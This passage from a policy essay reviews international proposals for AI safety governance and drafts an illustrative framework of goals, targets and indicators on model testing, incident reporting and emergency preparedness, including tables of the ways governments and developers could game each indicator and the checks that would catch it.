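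Some researchers oppose negotiating new goals at all. *No Need for New Goals* (Elsässer, Oo and four co-authors, 2026) argues that the SDGs have wide support but lack the institutions to carry them out, and that the post-2030 talks should be used to improve coordination, funding and the tracking of progress. This argument is persuasive for subjects that already have goals, such as hunger and schooling, but weaker for AI safety, which has none. It is still a good reason to decide who will pay for the testing before adopting an AI goal.

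Governments could also agree on a separate AI framework first and bring parts of it into the post-2030 agenda later. They did this for disasters, adopting the Sendai Framework in March 2015, six months before the SDGs. Its measures then shaped the SDG indicators on cities and climate. However, the IAEG-SDGs recalls that it sometimes had to follow such parallel agreements before anyone had fully worked out how to measure them. To avoid this, custodians would need to test the AI indicators before negotiators settled the post-2030 targets.

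## What would a small first framework look like?

A first framework could have four goals, seven targets and nine indicators. Most of the indicators would measure whether governments and developers test models, report failures and prepare for emergencies, because few measures of harm are ready to use. Several existing proposals include the same actions, but almost none gives an amount, a baseline or a deadline.

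### Existing proposals

An informal 2025 proposal for an AI governance standard comes closest to the SDGs. It sorts experts' recommendations under three goals and nine subgoals, covering matters such as developing safe AI, stopping bad actors and helping society withstand disruption. A government could use it to find gaps in its policies, and an international body could later set minimum objectives with deadlines. The proposal also maps how actions depend on one another. For example, governments would need a different plan if researchers failed to develop reliable tests for frontier models. But it has no indicators, so it can't be used to compare two countries' progress towards a subgoal.

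*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes 25 mechanisms centred on the UN. Countries would track advances in AI together, build shared safety tests and agree on how to classify risks. In an emergency they could suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. Regular evaluations would affect a country's international reputation, which is meant partly to discourage it from withdrawing.

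Each mechanism has an expected outcome, such as "rapid and effective responses", but no specified number of hours or date. The plan itself lists a lack of relevant indicators among the problems to solve. Missing indicators matter most for the reputation mechanism, because a government can easily dispute an unfavorable evaluation that isn't based on a defined measurement.

Finlay's *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes a shorter roadmap. Developers would publish their safety protocols and release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Incidents after release would be monitored and reported. The UN would give its scientific panel a formal channel into the Global Dialogue before the May 2027 meeting and set up a trust fund so that poorer participants could attend.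 A few countries would try cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators test products together under controlled conditions. The roadmap does not give the thresholds or a date by which all new systems should meet them.

Nine governments and nine companies went further on 9 November 2026 by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for testing frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. A standard format would be very useful for an indicator, because results in different formats are hard to combine. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training.

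Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. The published list of signatories includes Britain and France but not the United States or China. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral are on the list.

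Two weeks later, at a special summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help. Guterres wants governments to develop it "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The deadline applies only to writing the framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

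The Strategic Foresight Group wants countries to ensure that incidents are reported within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. This is one of the few proposals that include a number. OpenAI has proposed shared global measurements for classifying and tracking incidents in tests and in real use, Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*. A time limit is of little use without a shared classification, because developers would not know which incidents it covered.

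Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) already suggested that the UN's scientific panel develop metrics for AI and the Global Dialogue set targets. It focused on whether AI helps to achieve the SDGs, such as ending hunger, rather than on AI safety.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below is an illustration. No government or international body has proposed it. It takes the elements that recur in the existing proposals and adds amounts and dates.

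| Goal | Targets |
|---|---|
| Independent bodies test dangerous capabilities before release | From January 2030, an independent body tests every new frontier model for severe misuse and loss of control before release. By the end of 2028, every country with a frontier developer has the legal power to stop a release. |
| Developers and governments report incidents and learn from them | By 2030, 18 of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, up from 6 in 2026. From 2029, developers report every severe incident within 72 hours of discovering it. |
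| States can respond to an AI emergency | By 2030, at least 100 countries have taken part in a cross-border exercise for an AI emergency. |
| Countries without frontier developers share in testing and warnings | By 2030, half of these countries have tested a frontier model in a local language. From 2029, every UN member can receive and answer an emergency warning within 24 hours. |

The nine indicators follow. The data tiers assume, as before, that governments adopt the best method now available.

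| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Type | Data tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models tested | New frontier models that an independent body tested before release | New frontier models that developers released that year | Process | II |
| 2. Power to stop a release | Countries whose law gives the government this power | Countries with a frontier developer | Structural | I |
| 3. Stable incident reporting | Countries at level S or A | The 24 countries in the 2026 assessment | Mostly structural | II |
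| 4. Prompt reports | Severe incidents that developers reported within 72 hours of discovery | Severe incidents that developers reported | Process | II |
| 5. Repeated failures | Severe incidents whose cause an earlier report had described | Severe incidents with a known cause | Outcome | III |
| 6. Emergency exercises | Countries that joined a cross-border exercise with an AI scenario in the past two years | UN members | Process | II |
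| 7. Hospitals that cope without AI | Hospitals that restored normal care within a time limit | Hospitals that inspectors chose for a surprise exercise | Outcome, in a simulation | III |
| 8. Local-language tests | Countries whose own experts tested a frontier model in a local language that year | Countries without a frontier developer | Process | II |
| 9. Warnings answered | Countries that answered a practice warning within 24 hours | UN members | Process | II |

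The indicators for repeated failures and hospital exercises have no numerical targets yet because nobody has the data to set them. They help show whether the other measures are working. Prompt reports would achieve little if developers kept making the same mistakes, and a country could attend many exercises without its hospitals becoming better prepared.

Each indicator also needs a custodian and a second measurement to catch the likeliest form of gaming:

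| Indicator | Possible custodian | Likeliest form of gaming | Paired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models tested | The international network of testing institutes, joined by Chinese experts | A developer calls a new model a minor update | Testers compare a sample of "minor updates" with the previous versions |
| 2. Power to stop a release | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | A government passes a law it never intends to use | A public record of what the government did after each failed test |
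| 3. Stable incident reporting | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | A government opens a reporting channel that nobody uses | Number of reports that the channel handled |
| 4. Prompt reports | OECD, with experts from non-member countries | A developer stops looking for incidents | Inspectors search a random sample of developers' logs |
| 5. Repeated failures | OECD, with experts from non-member countries | A developer describes an old cause as a new one | Independent reviewers classify a sample of causes |
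| 6. Emergency exercises | UNDRR | Officials follow a script that they have seen in advance | Foreign observers report on what went wrong |
| 7. Hospitals that cope without AI | WHO | A hospital brings in extra staff because it has learned the date | Staff numbers that day compared with a normal day |
| 8. Local-language tests | The international network of testing institutes | Experts run one short translated test and ignore the results | Share of the serious faults they found that developers fixed |
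| 9. Warnings answered | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Governments answer practice warnings but keep real ones to their allies | The UN scientific panel reviews who received warnings about the past year's incidents |

The paired checks double the number of figures to collect. If that is too many, the framework should drop an indicator and its check together, because an unchecked indicator may do more harm than no indicator.

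The custodian should publish which governments have the power to stop a release, as well as the percentage that do. Only four countries host the companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, so a single new law would raise that figure by 25 percentage points. A government without the power would also find it harder to ignore a table that names it than a percentage.

The indicator on repeated failures could mislead because the share of repeats could rise even if developers were learning. As the archive of incident reports grows, a new incident is more likely to match an old one. Reviewers could limit this effect by counting an incident as a repeat only if its cause appeared in reports from the previous two years.

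The emergency goal responds to a demand from small states. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her government to be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". But a government could not safely cut off a model that its hospitals depended on. A surprise exercise would test whether the hospitals could manage without it. WHO has relevant experience from Polaris II, a multinational exercise it ran in April 2026 to test how countries share information and mobilise staff in a disease outbreak.

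Local-language tests would let countries without frontier developers contribute something useful. Guterres told the Barbados summit that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in African languages, Caribbean creoles and others. Developers in California or Beijing may have nobody who can spot a dangerous answer in Barbadian creole. The number of tests is also a better indicator than the number of officials who attend training courses, because developers can act on the test results.

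### The baseline of 6 out of 24

The incident-reporting target has the best baseline in the draft. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in 6 of the 24 countries it assessed, or 25%. Its researchers asked whether each country had:

- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- rules that also cover near misses
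- a way to pass the information to other bodies
- records of handling specific incidents
- official responses to incidents in public databases

Governments cannot improve this baseline by delaying work, because the evidence stops at 31 August 2026. But the sample does not represent all countries. It has 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries, and the researchers chose countries partly because public information was available. If none of the other 169 UN members had stable arrangements, the global share would be 6 out of 193, or 3%.

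For this reason, the target applies to the same 24 countries throughout. Suppose the number with stable arrangements rose from 6 to 9, while the researchers added 26 countries, of which two had such arrangements. The share would then be:

(9 + 2) ÷ (24 + 26) = 22%

The published figure would fall from 25% to 22% even though three more of the original countries had succeeded. The custodian could assess new countries from the start but report them separately until each has its own baseline.

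The researchers credit France, Germany and Italy, all in the original group, with EU regulations that apply directly to them, so one change in EU law could improve the answers for all three. Reaching 18 would require 12 more countries in about four years. Nobody yet knows whether that is realistic, so governments should review the number after two years without changing the baseline.

### How an indicator could improve while safety got worse

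The share of prompt reports shows how an indicator can mislead even when every report is accurate. Its formula is:

prompt reports = (severe incidents reported within 72 hours of discovery ÷ severe incidents reported) × 100

Suppose developers report 40 severe incidents in 2028, 24 of them within 72 hours. The indicator is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. In 2029 they report 30 severe incidents, 27 of them on time, and the indicator rises to 90%. A minister could present this as a success, with fewer incidents and faster reports.

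Now suppose that developers had cut the teams that search their logs for signs of trouble. They would miss many of the subtle incidents, which take longest to investigate. They would still hear about the obvious ones, for example when a hospital complained, and could report those quickly. The full figures, which nobody outside the example could see, might be:

| | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents that happened | 50 | 100 |
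| Severe incidents that developers reported | 40 | 30 |
| Reports within 72 hours of discovery | 24 | 27 |
| Published indicator | 60% | 90% |
| Prompt reports as a share of all severe incidents | 48% | 27% |

The number of severe incidents has doubled, and regulators hear promptly about a much smaller share of them. The average time from an incident to its discovery might also fall, because the incidents that take longest to find would no longer be in the data. A framework that published only these two measures of speed would show progress on both.

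The search of developers' logs could reveal the problem. Suppose inspectors search a random tenth of the logs each year. In 2028 they find five severe incidents, four of which developers had reported. In 2029 they find ten, three of which developers had reported. The estimated share reported falls from 80% to 30%. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but such a large fall would justify a wider search.

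The search would still miss incidents involving open models that people run on their own computers, because the developer has no logs of that use. Hospitals, banks and other users would have to report those incidents.

### Two attractive indicators to leave out

**The time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards** would fit well under the first goal, but teams do not yet share a common test, and a government could improve its result by hiring a weaker team. The network of testing institutes could first ask several teams to attack the same models. If their times were similar, governments could add the indicator at the first review.

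**Computing power for developing countries** would be much easier to measure. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A custodian could count the processors in each pool, and the indicator would be popular with many of the governments whose votes the framework would need. But more computing power does not by itself make AI safer. A country could use its share to run untested models, and the indicator would still improve.

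Leaving it out could reduce support for the framework. Richer countries could lower that risk by paying for computing time for local-language tests. The framework would then count the tests countries carried out rather than the processors they received.
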